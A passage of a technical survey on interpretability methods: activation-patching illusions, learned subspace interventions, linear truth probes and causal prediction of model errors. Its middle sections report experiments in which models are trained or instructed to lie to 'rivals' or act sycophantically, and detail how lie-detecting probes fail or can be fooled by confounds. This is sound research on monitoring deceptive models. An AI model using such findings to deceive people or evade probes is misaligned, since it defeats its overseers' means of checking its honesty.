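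This may explain Peter Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME edits work even in layers where the edited fact doesn't seem to be stored. ROME changes a fact by making a small adjustment to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely approximates a ROME edit. The intervention stopped working when they removed the null-space part of that direction. An edit can therefore create a new pathway to the new answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the old one.

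### Two meanings of "explanation"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these effects illusions. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper.

The reply treats the effects as facts about the geometry of the network. If we describe the plane of h1 and h2 by its two diagonals, the small network computes

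output = x − x + x

where the first two terms come from the diagonals and the third comes from h3. Patching the first diagonal replaces the first x with 3, which gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. This description is as accurate as the one in which h3 does all the work.

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Geiger and colleagues describe causal abstraction as a theory of intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's details. Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm with an IIA of 100% a faithful explanation of the network under the interventions tested. By this standard, "x is stored along v" is a correct finding about patches along v, and someone can use it to control the output.

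Makelov and colleagues instead ask what carries the information in an ordinary run. They admit that a true explanation is hard to define, and that the distinction is artificial in the small network because rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles. For GPT-2, they assume that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units. A rotation that made the MLP direction look like the model's real variable would have to mix activations from components that seem to have different functions.

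The MLP might still contain two pathways for name order that cancel each other in ordinary runs. But if the same patch works in most MLPs between communicating components, even when the MLP weights are random, this cancellation would have to occur almost everywhere. That is a good reason to doubt that the model uses the MLP direction to predict names, although someone who only wants to change the answer could still patch that direction.

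### Problems with the null-space test

Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, h3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), and it too has a part in the null space:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If we patch with only the second vector, using the same formula, the output rises from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. This increase is 20% of the original effect, so h3 appears to fail the test.

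This result depends on leaving the second vector at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one restores the full effect. But the test is still uninformative after rescaling, because the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also recovers its full effect. The network has a single output, so the only direction outside the null space is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both tests patch along it. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, but the model could still use a direction that fails it.

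In their reply, Wu and colleagues are also sceptical of the GPT-2 results. They consider a patch that changes the answer in only 4.2% of cases a failure to find anything. They point out that halving the logit difference can be trivial, since lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 is enough. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by noting that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with effects this size would together change the answer.

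The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after the ninth layer and 4% in the MLP. They would reject the MLP direction because its IIA is low, while Makelov and colleagues would reject it because of how it works. If someone found an MLP direction with a larger effect, only Makelov and colleagues' reason would still apply.

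The reply's criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction came from one pair of facts, so the algorithm it matches could be "return the source's answer", which predicts nothing about other facts. Researchers can avoid this by learning a direction from many examples and testing it on unrelated ones, but the MLP direction for name order passed such a test.

### Activations that no input produces

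The state (2, 1, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run of the small network, because h2 is always 0. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions create such states and when this matters.

Suppose a network's activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural activations form a convex region, neuron-by-neuron patching can always produce activations outside it unless the region is a box aligned with the neurons. In language models, they found unnatural activations after adding the average difference between two groups, after reconstructing activations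 with a sparse autoencoder and after patching with DAS.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Changes within the null space don't undermine a claim about the output. For example, patching h3 in the small network gives (1, 0, 3), which is also unnatural because h1 and h3 are always equal in ordinary runs. The output doesn't depend on h1, so the mismatch doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it would matter to someone studying h1 itself.

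An unnatural state is more misleading when it activates a hidden pathway. One of their examples is a network with four activations (a, b, c, d) that chooses class A if the sum of three hidden units is above 0. The third unit is max(0, a + b − c − d). Natural inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is 0 for all four of these inputs, and the other two recognise class A.

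The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the third unit to 0.5 and the other two to 0. The network now chooses A, as intended, but it does so through the third unit, as it never does for a natural A input. Adding the same vector to the second B input makes the network choose A through the first unit, as it would for a natural A input. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers could not tell these cases apart.

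The damage may also appear only in another context. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context number that can make the model more likely to choose C. The model still classifies the patched input as A when this number is below 0.75, but as C when it is between 0.75 and 1. It classifies no unpatched input as C in that range. Detecting all such cases would require testing every context.

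Their remedy is to penalise unnatural states while learning the patch. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the intended values of the variables, and average them to get a target h*. They then add a penalty to the training objective of DAS:

½·‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h*)

where ĥ is the patched state and cos is the cosine similarity. In the small network, the target for a patch from x = 3 is (3, 0, 3). The diagonal direction misses it by √6, whereas a patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly, so the penalty would favour the second direction.

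In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, the researchers tried a version that used only the penalty and applied it only to the directions for the variables. Their measure of the distance between patched and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. This version also did better than ordinary DAS when the researchers learned the directions on some classes and tested them on others.

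The improvement on new classes is encouraging, but those data were simple. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The method discourages harmless changes along with harmful ones. Like the economists' preference for modest policy changes, it lowers the risk without identifying the structure.

### Learned patches that do more than the whole state

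DAS can exaggerate an effect even when it finds a direction that the model uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned patches with whole-state patching, which copies all the activations at the same location. Whole-state patching has nothing to train, so its effect can't come from a training objective.

If we split a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state, exactly in a linear network and approximately in others. In the small network, patching the two diagonals and h3 separately changes the output by 2, −2 and 2, and patching the whole state changes it by 2. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

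For a unit direction d, the approximate effect is

effect = (w·d)·(d·Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the source and base activations, and w measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. The largest possible effect is ½·(w·Δ + ‖w‖·‖Δ‖), while the whole state gives w·Δ. In the small network, Δ = (2, 0, 2) and w = (0, 2, 1), so the whole state changes the output by 2 but the best direction changes it by 4.16. A method that rewards the largest effect would turn an input of 1 into an output of 5.16, although the source input was 3.

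The usual objective for DAS rewards a higher probability for the source's answer, even after the patch has matched the effect of changing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how far patches exceed that effect in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last activations before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Some direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect ranged across models from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of copying the whole state.

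When they used the same starting points but trained to match the whole-state effect, the resulting effect was typically within about 3% of it. Only the objective had changed, so this is strong evidence that the objective caused most of the excess. It also means that searching at a bottleneck doesn't prevent exaggerated effects.

In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, the input was a movie review containing the words "I cherished it" and the source was a negative review. In the eleventh layer of a small Qwen model, copying the whole state at the verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the whole input, while copying only the direction DAS learned produced 86%. Most of the difference arose because the patch made the last word attend to the verb more than usual. When the researchers held attention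 at its ordinary values, the effect of copying the learned direction fell to about 9%.

At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Still, a map of where DAS succeeds would include many places through which little or none of the information reaches the model's answer.

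The comparison also changes how to interpret rankings of methods. In the published results of CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate variables, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this difference to the excess rather than to DAS finding better locations.

A direction isn't necessarily wrong because patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole hidden state. The residual direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state, but its connections to particular heads still support it. Comparing effect sizes can also miss a wrong direction. In the small network, patching the diagonal direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden state.

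### Controls for an intervention

We can also test the controls on the small network, because we know that the diagonal direction works through the dormant unit and h3 does not. All the patches in this table copy from x = 3 into x = 1.

| Control | Diagonal direction | h3 | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole hidden state | Output rises by 2, as with the patch | Output rises by 2, as with the patch | No |
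| Remove the direction from the state | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 | No |
| Check whether the patched state is natural | It isn't | It isn't | No |
| Copy every unit that the direction involves | No effect | Output rises by 2 | Yes |
| Repeat the patch with h2 held at 0 | No effect | Output rises by 2 | Yes |

Removing the diagonal direction fails as a control because it changes h2, the same dormant unit that the patch disturbs, from 0 to −0.5. A drop in performance after removing a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

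The comparison with a whole component works if the researcher chooses the right component. Copying h1 and h2 reveals the problem, but copying the entire hidden layer hides it because that also copies h3. In GPT-2, the equivalent of copying h1 and h2 was to copy the MLP's activations separately from the residual stream that bypasses it. A researcher should report the effect of patching the learned direction alongside the effects of patching the smallest natural component that contains it and the whole state at that location. If the learned direction has a much larger effect than either, the difference needs an explanation.

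Holding h2 at 0 is the most direct control, but it requires knowing which parts are normally inactive. In a language model, researchers can start by repeating the patch with attention held at its ordinary values. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect under this restriction, so holding attention fixed doesn't block all patching effects. If patching a learned subspace loses its effect, that effect may depend on attention that the patch created. Some tasks normally depend on changes in attention, as in the name-prediction circuit, so a drop is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the subspace.

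The researcher can then look for components that write to the direction and components that read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual stream. Repeating the search with the component's weights randomized shows how large an effect the method can produce when the component has learned nothing.

A patched state doesn't have to be natural, but researchers should check that the unnatural part doesn't affect the output, and they should repeat the patch in different contexts. Grant and colleagues' example with a third class shows why researchers who make a claim about the direction should say which contexts they tested.

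## Linear probes for truth in unfamiliar contexts

A probe doesn't change the network, so it can't activate a dormant pathway as a patch can. But it is a reduced-form explanation, so it may fail in new conditions. People would like to use probes to detect when a language model outputs a statement that it internally represents as false. These probes are usually trained on simple statements, which are very different from the situations where detection matters most.

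### How a truth probe is trained

To train a linear probe for truth, a researcher collects true and false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France". The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression chooses the probe's weights w and constant k so that the score w·h + k is high for true statements and low for false ones. A simpler method, which often works about as well, sets w to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

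Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 0 means the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one.

A high AUROC shows that w separates the true statements from the false ones, but any property that the true statements share and the false ones lack would make this possible. For example, suppose a model is given a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. One activation, a, is 1 or −1 depending on the bit. Another, b, is 2 or −2 depending on the answer the model should give.

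| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for | (a, b) | Probe trained on allies: 2a + 4b | Probe trained on both: 2a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

Training on allies only gives a difference of averages of (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), so the score is 2a + 4b. This probe is always right about allies and always wrong about rivals, even though a still encodes the correct answer. It gives b more weight because b varies more. If a were 2 or −2 and b were 1 or −1, the same training would produce a probe that is right about rivals too. When the training data includes both kinds of speaker, b averages out and the score is 2a.

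### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) played this game with real models. The system prompt contains the bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two answers, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a letter.

Jayabahu calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on every example used to train a probe. Here the labels are the true bit and the answer the task requires. With allies they are identical, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training it for the other. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

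Jayabahu trained one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude instead that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

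The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The extra data probably doesn't explain the difference, since a probe that only lacked data would score near 0.5, not near 0. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both speakers stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests the model computed the bit, but no model lied reliably in this version.

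Training on allies doesn't always produce a backwards probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained with different wordings of the instruction to deceive were both perfect on held-out allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. We would expect this from the table, because training on allies doesn't determine the choice between a and b, so small differences can affect it.

Comparisons between prompts can be misleading when each prompt gets its own probe. Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 wordings, and the scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them, so most of the variation came from retraining the probe.

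### Probes trained on one kind of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes carry over between domains in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy data, the model changes its answer to an exam question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted data, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it isn't what the user expects.

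Within each domain, probes scored above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. The labels probably explain part of this low score, because a probe trained on data in which true statements count as lies will rank ordinary facts in reverse if it partly tracks literal truth.

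One probe trained on all the domains did about as well everywhere as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. This is a good reason not to infer from failed transfer that each domain has its own notion of truth. But it is less clear that the general direction represents truth. A true statement is labeled "honest" when the user asks for a fact, but a false one is labeled "honest" when the user asks for dishonesty. A direction that fits both cases can't represent literal truth alone. It can't simply represent agreement with the user either, because in the sycophancy data, agreeing with the user counts as lying.

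The researchers could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer, using

(w_A·Σ·w_B)/√((w_A·Σ·w_A)(w_B·Σ·w_B))

where w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on the two domains and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity between the weights. This formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes its success less surprising. It also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, so it can't warn anyone about a domain for which they have no labels.

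### Compliance and the model's own opinion

Some truth probes have apparently learned to recognise answers that follow instructions, which in ordinary training data are usually the true ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe scores the true answer "(13)" and the false answer "[11]". Seven of nine probes based on earlier work had an AUROC below 0.2 on this test in Llama 3.3 70B, meaning they usually ranked false answers above true ones.

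The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the test with brackets, as expected, because its training data separated truth from compliance. It also scored 0.976 on answers that the model gave in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which is better evidence because its training data included no roles. Other properties are probably confounded with truth too. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes was nearly perfect on the test with roles and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same role.

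A probe trained to detect correct answers can also pick up whether the model judges its own answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films and then judge whether their answers were right. A probe for correctness should rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Probes trained only on correctness labels from one subject and tested on the other did the opposite in all eight transfers.

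These probes did transfer, but they tracked the model's judgement rather than the truth. Lu selected questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how often judgement and truth conflict in ordinary use. Whether confusing them is harmful also depends on the purpose, since a probe for the model's beliefs may suit someone looking for lies, but someone looking for medical errors needs to know what is true.

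### Perfect transfer with a shared template

A probe can pass a transfer test by detecting a confound that is present in both the training and test data. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history in a small Qwen model, and tested each one on the other two subjects. All six scores were 1.000. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, which began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the role-play prompt would also score 1.000.

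Nyoma points out this problem and reports a harder test, in which some lies came from a bluffing game instead. The probes were trained on one format and tested on the other. Their average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 when the model family also changed. This is better evidence of a shared signal, but in both formats the model was told to deceive someone, so the probes may have detected that instruction.

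In Jayabahu's experiments, probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions still did so when the response made no claim that could be false, with scores between 0.66 and 0.95 on new games and wordings.

Putting true and false answers after the same prompt prevents a probe from using the prompt to tell them apart. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with their role-play data, where the prompt had previously revealed which answers were true. The scores of two of the older probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and from 0.901 to 0.328.

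### Separating kinds of shift

A new dataset usually changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a probe fail. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed them separately. They trained probes in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions. They rewrote the questions in other styles (registers), held out some medical specialties, and tried two other collections of exam questions (corpora). The average AUROC on familiar data was 0.775.

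| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style, such as clinical notes or slang | 0.10 |
| Corpus: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Corpus: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Including all the styles in training recovered about 0.06 of the loss from style. Rewriting the MedMCQA questions in the format of the training data barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.561 to 0.559. Mishra and colleagues also found the drop on MedMCQA too large for topic and style together to explain, so they suspect the way the exam writers wrote the wrong answers.

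The probe in Lu's experiment might be detecting the reply that the model is about to give. It uses the activations just before the model replies to a question about whether an answer is medically correct. For the two larger models, the probability of replying "Yes" predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

The length of the answer also seems to matter. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's output was correct. They scored each probe on how well it ranked outputs, with 1 for the best possible ranking and 0 for a random one. With short answers, a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 on familiar data and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. With long answers, the same change lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.04.

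The long answers differ from the short ones in task as well as length, because they came from summaries and medical research questions. The measure of correctness also affects the results. When a language model judged the outputs, the same probe's score for long answers fell from 0.33 to 0.08, and it kept more of its performance in several milder shifts. For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own output scored 0.57 without any training, better than almost every probe under a shift.

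### Three diagnoses of a failed probe

When a truth probe fails in a new context, the probed layer may no longer contain information about truth, the model may encode that information differently, or the probe may have been detecting something merely correlated with truth all along. Two experiments together can distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can train a new probe on labelled examples from the new context, or they can keep the old probe and test it on examples in which truth varies independently of the suspected proxy, so that true and false statements each occur with and without the proxy.

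| Diagnosis | New probe, trained in the new context | Old probe, with truth and the proxy varied independently |
|---|---|---|
| The information is gone | Stays at chance on new examples | Can't distinguish true from false when the proxy is held fixed |
| The model encodes it differently | Works | Ranks true and false badly or in reverse, even when the proxy is held fixed |
| The probe read a proxy | Works, if the information is also present | Follows the proxy, even when truth is held fixed |

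In the first experiment, Stacey and colleagues found that new linear probes still worked within each dataset, so the information had not disappeared. They conclude that its relation to the activations had changed. But the same result could occur if the original probe had detected a proxy for truth.

The two properties have to vary independently because otherwise the last two diagnoses can look identical. With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the bit, so the AUROC would be near 0 whether the probe follows the required answer or the model has reversed its code for truth. In Jayabahu's probe for both kinds of speaker, a single direction ranks the true bit correctly for allies and rivals, so there is no need to suppose that the code was reversed. This isn't conclusive, since a probe with thousands of weights could combine a separate direction for each kind of speaker.

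*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) gives direct evidence that context can change how a model encodes truth. The paper measures the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions, first without a relevant passage in the prompt and then with one. In four models, the two differences were almost perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but they never pointed in the same direction. The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The angle alone doesn't show that a probe trained without the passage will fail, because its direction may still separate true from false when the passage is added.

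In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few examples, the direction ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. The researchers suspected that the direction tracked the answer expected of the model, so they trained another probe on data that included opposite-day examples.

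The new probe kept working for general facts during long conversations about consciousness or chakras, but it ranked answers about the conversation's topic in reverse. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the ranking switched back and forth with the role. If the model had simply reversed its code for truth, the general facts would have been affected too. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing. The model's answers changed in the same way, with its accuracy on questions about chakras falling from 78% to 0%.

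The model may represent the truth of these claims differently while it plays the role, or the probe may detect what the role would say. Distinguishing between these explanations would require questions about the same topic for which the role's answer is sometimes true and sometimes false.

### Information that is readable but unused

Finding the right direction would still not show that the model uses it. Jayabahu's best probe ranked the true bit perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma model, but adding its direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a Gemma model only instructed to deceive, the direction from the allies-only probe changed the answers more, although that probe's predictions of the truth were inverted.

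Ying and colleagues similarly found that, in a smaller Llama model, steering along most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along a general direction slightly reduced it. These failures don't prove that a model ignores the information, since adding the same vector to every run is a crude intervention.

Interventions can also work where reading the activations fails. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector changed the output as intended, although three methods of reading the answer from the activations had all failed. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use some information.

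Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether latent reasoning models use the information that can be decoded from them. These models feed internal vectors, called latent thoughts, back in as input for several steps before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search through possible paths in graph problems, and intermediate results in arithmetic.

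Aswal and colleagues trained small models based on GPT-2, including a control with fixed, learned tokens in place of the latent thoughts. The control showed the same search pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that feeding the vectors back produces a search. When they removed the latent thoughts from the trained Coconut model, the one with the reported search, accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on graph problems, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic.

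Removing the latent thoughts shows only whether a model works without them, so the researchers also patched the thoughts from one problem into a run on another. On graph problems, this did nothing to restore the first problem's answer, so the readable search pattern seems to play little part in Coconut's answers to them. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together had a strong effect in Coconut.

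The arithmetic result doesn't establish that the model uses the decoded intermediate results, because the patch also copied everything else in the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found that much of the effect often came from a few directions in each thought. A researcher could train a probe on those directions, or on other variables that interventions have connected to the output, instead of on whatever is easiest to decode.

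## Predicting errors on new inputs from causal variables

There is a statistical reason to expect that the causes of an outcome will keep predicting it in new conditions where mere correlates fail.

### Causes and correlates

Suppose that x affects y, and y affects z:

y = x + e

z = y + f

Here x, e and f are independent, with mean 0 and variances 1, 1 and 0.5. In familiar data, z predicts y better than x does. The best prediction from z is 0.8z, which has an average squared error of 0.4, while predicting that y equals x gives an error of 1.

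Now someone sets z by hand, with the same variance as before but no relation to y. The prediction 0.8z has an error of 3.6, worse than the error of 2 from always guessing 0. The prediction from x still has an error of 1, no matter how the distribution of x changes.

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state the general principle that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when interventions change any variables except the outcome itself. Economists have discussed this property as "autonomy" since the 1940s.

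The principle does not cover changes to the equation for y. For example, if e becomes more variable, the prediction from x gets worse. The principle can also fail if the predictor leaves out a direct cause, or if a hidden variable influences both x and y. It also requires knowing how y depends on x over the whole range of new values. In the three-unit network from the beginning, the input x1 causes the output, but data with only zeros and ones lead to the wrong prediction for x1 = 3.

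Peters and colleagues use the principle in reverse to find causes. They compare data from several environments and keep every set of variables whose relation to the outcome appears the same in all of them. They then identify as causes only the variables that belong to every remaining set. In one of their examples, a gene's activity varied more after researchers disabled other genes. But the distribution of that gene's activity, given the activity of a second gene, did not detectably change, so the second gene is a plausible cause. If the environments are too similar, many sets remain and the method may identify no causes.

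Sometimes an effect differs in a new setting but we can still calculate it. Pearl and Bareinboim's work on transportability gives conditions for this. In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common each value of some variable z is, and the effect in the new setting is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z)·P*(z)

where the sum is over the values of z and the asterisk marks the new setting. For example, suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse 90% of English prompts and 50% of Spanish ones. If 80% of the test prompts are in English, the overall refusal rate is 82%. For users who write 20% of their prompts in English, the formula predicts 58%. The prediction is wrong if those users' prompts also differ in some other way that matters, such as containing a new jailbreak.

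### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether the internal causes of a language model's answer predict when the answer will be wrong. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of an algorithm.

| Task | What the model has to do | Causal variable | Changes to the prompts |
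|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | Give the name that occurs only once | Whether that name came first or second | Names of Chinese poets; a question about a story |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether the price passes each bound | Another currency; typos |
| RAVEL | Give a city's country | The country | A Japanese template; example cities from Suriname |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option | Options named "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option claiming that A is correct |
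| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a rephrased prompt |

The changes do not affect how each task should be solved. The researchers selected changes that lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. They then built test sets in which the model answered half the prompts correctly, and scored each prediction method by AUROC.

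### Counterfactual simulation

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the causal variable in its usual way. For the name task it works as follows:

1. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, the researchers run distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspace that stores the position of the right name.
2. They run the model on a new prompt and record the activations in that subspace.
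3. They copy these activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. They count how often the output is the name that the algorithm predicts. If the new prompt's right name came second, each patched run should output the second name in its own sentence.

If 9 of 10 patched runs give the predicted name, the new prompt scores 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer without clearly computing the position. Huang and colleagues assume that such an answer is more likely to be wrong.

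The principle about direct causes supports predictions of what the model will answer, but it does not justify this assumption, because correctness also depends on what the right answer is. The expected position in step 4 can come either from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. Anyone who can read the position from the prompt already knows the right name and does not need the method. If the position comes from the model's answer, a model that confidently computes the wrong position and answers accordingly will get a high score.

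Another method, value probing, takes less compute because it requires no patching once DAS has found the subspace. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from that subspace. A new prompt's score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value, so activations that fall between "first" and "second" score low.

The researchers compared both methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own output) and with ordinary probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table gives each method's AUROC on the name task.

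| Method | Familiar prompts | Chinese names | Question about a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words of the answer | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.650 |
| Correctness probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.444 |
| Correctness probe on the causal variable | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.665 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 | 0.805 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.815 |

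The ordinary probe on the last token did well on familiar prompts but fell to 0.444 on questions about a story. This is slightly below chance, but not clearly different from it given how much the scores varied between samples. Training the same kind of probe on the causal variable raised the score to 0.665, so part of the improvement comes from using the causal variable instead of the last token. The rest comes from checking whether the variable has a clear value, instead of learning what right and wrong answers looked like in the training data.

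Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 shifted settings and raised the average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods. It was also less affected by larger shifts. On the RAVEL task, the researchers tested prompts with example cities from seven countries. The AUROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 with examples from Vietnam to 0.739 with examples from Suriname, where the model made the most mistakes. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947.

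### Where knowing the cause helped little

One of the two exceptions was MMLU with renamed options, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.765 and an ordinary probe scored 0.784. Counterfactual simulation also did slightly worse than the model's confidence on familiar MMLU questions. The questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, but the proposed algorithm describes only how the model selects an option once it has an answer, which a model that knows no law can still do perfectly.

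The other exception was the Harry Potter task with longer passages, where the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation 0.860.

A variable can have a strong causal effect and still predict errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found that representations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had very high IIA but predicted errors poorly on new inputs. The researchers attribute this to the model computing these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always read a price correctly but sometimes compare it incorrectly with the upper bound. Patching the price would then work equally well whether the model's original answer was right or wrong.

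### Changes that leave the task the same

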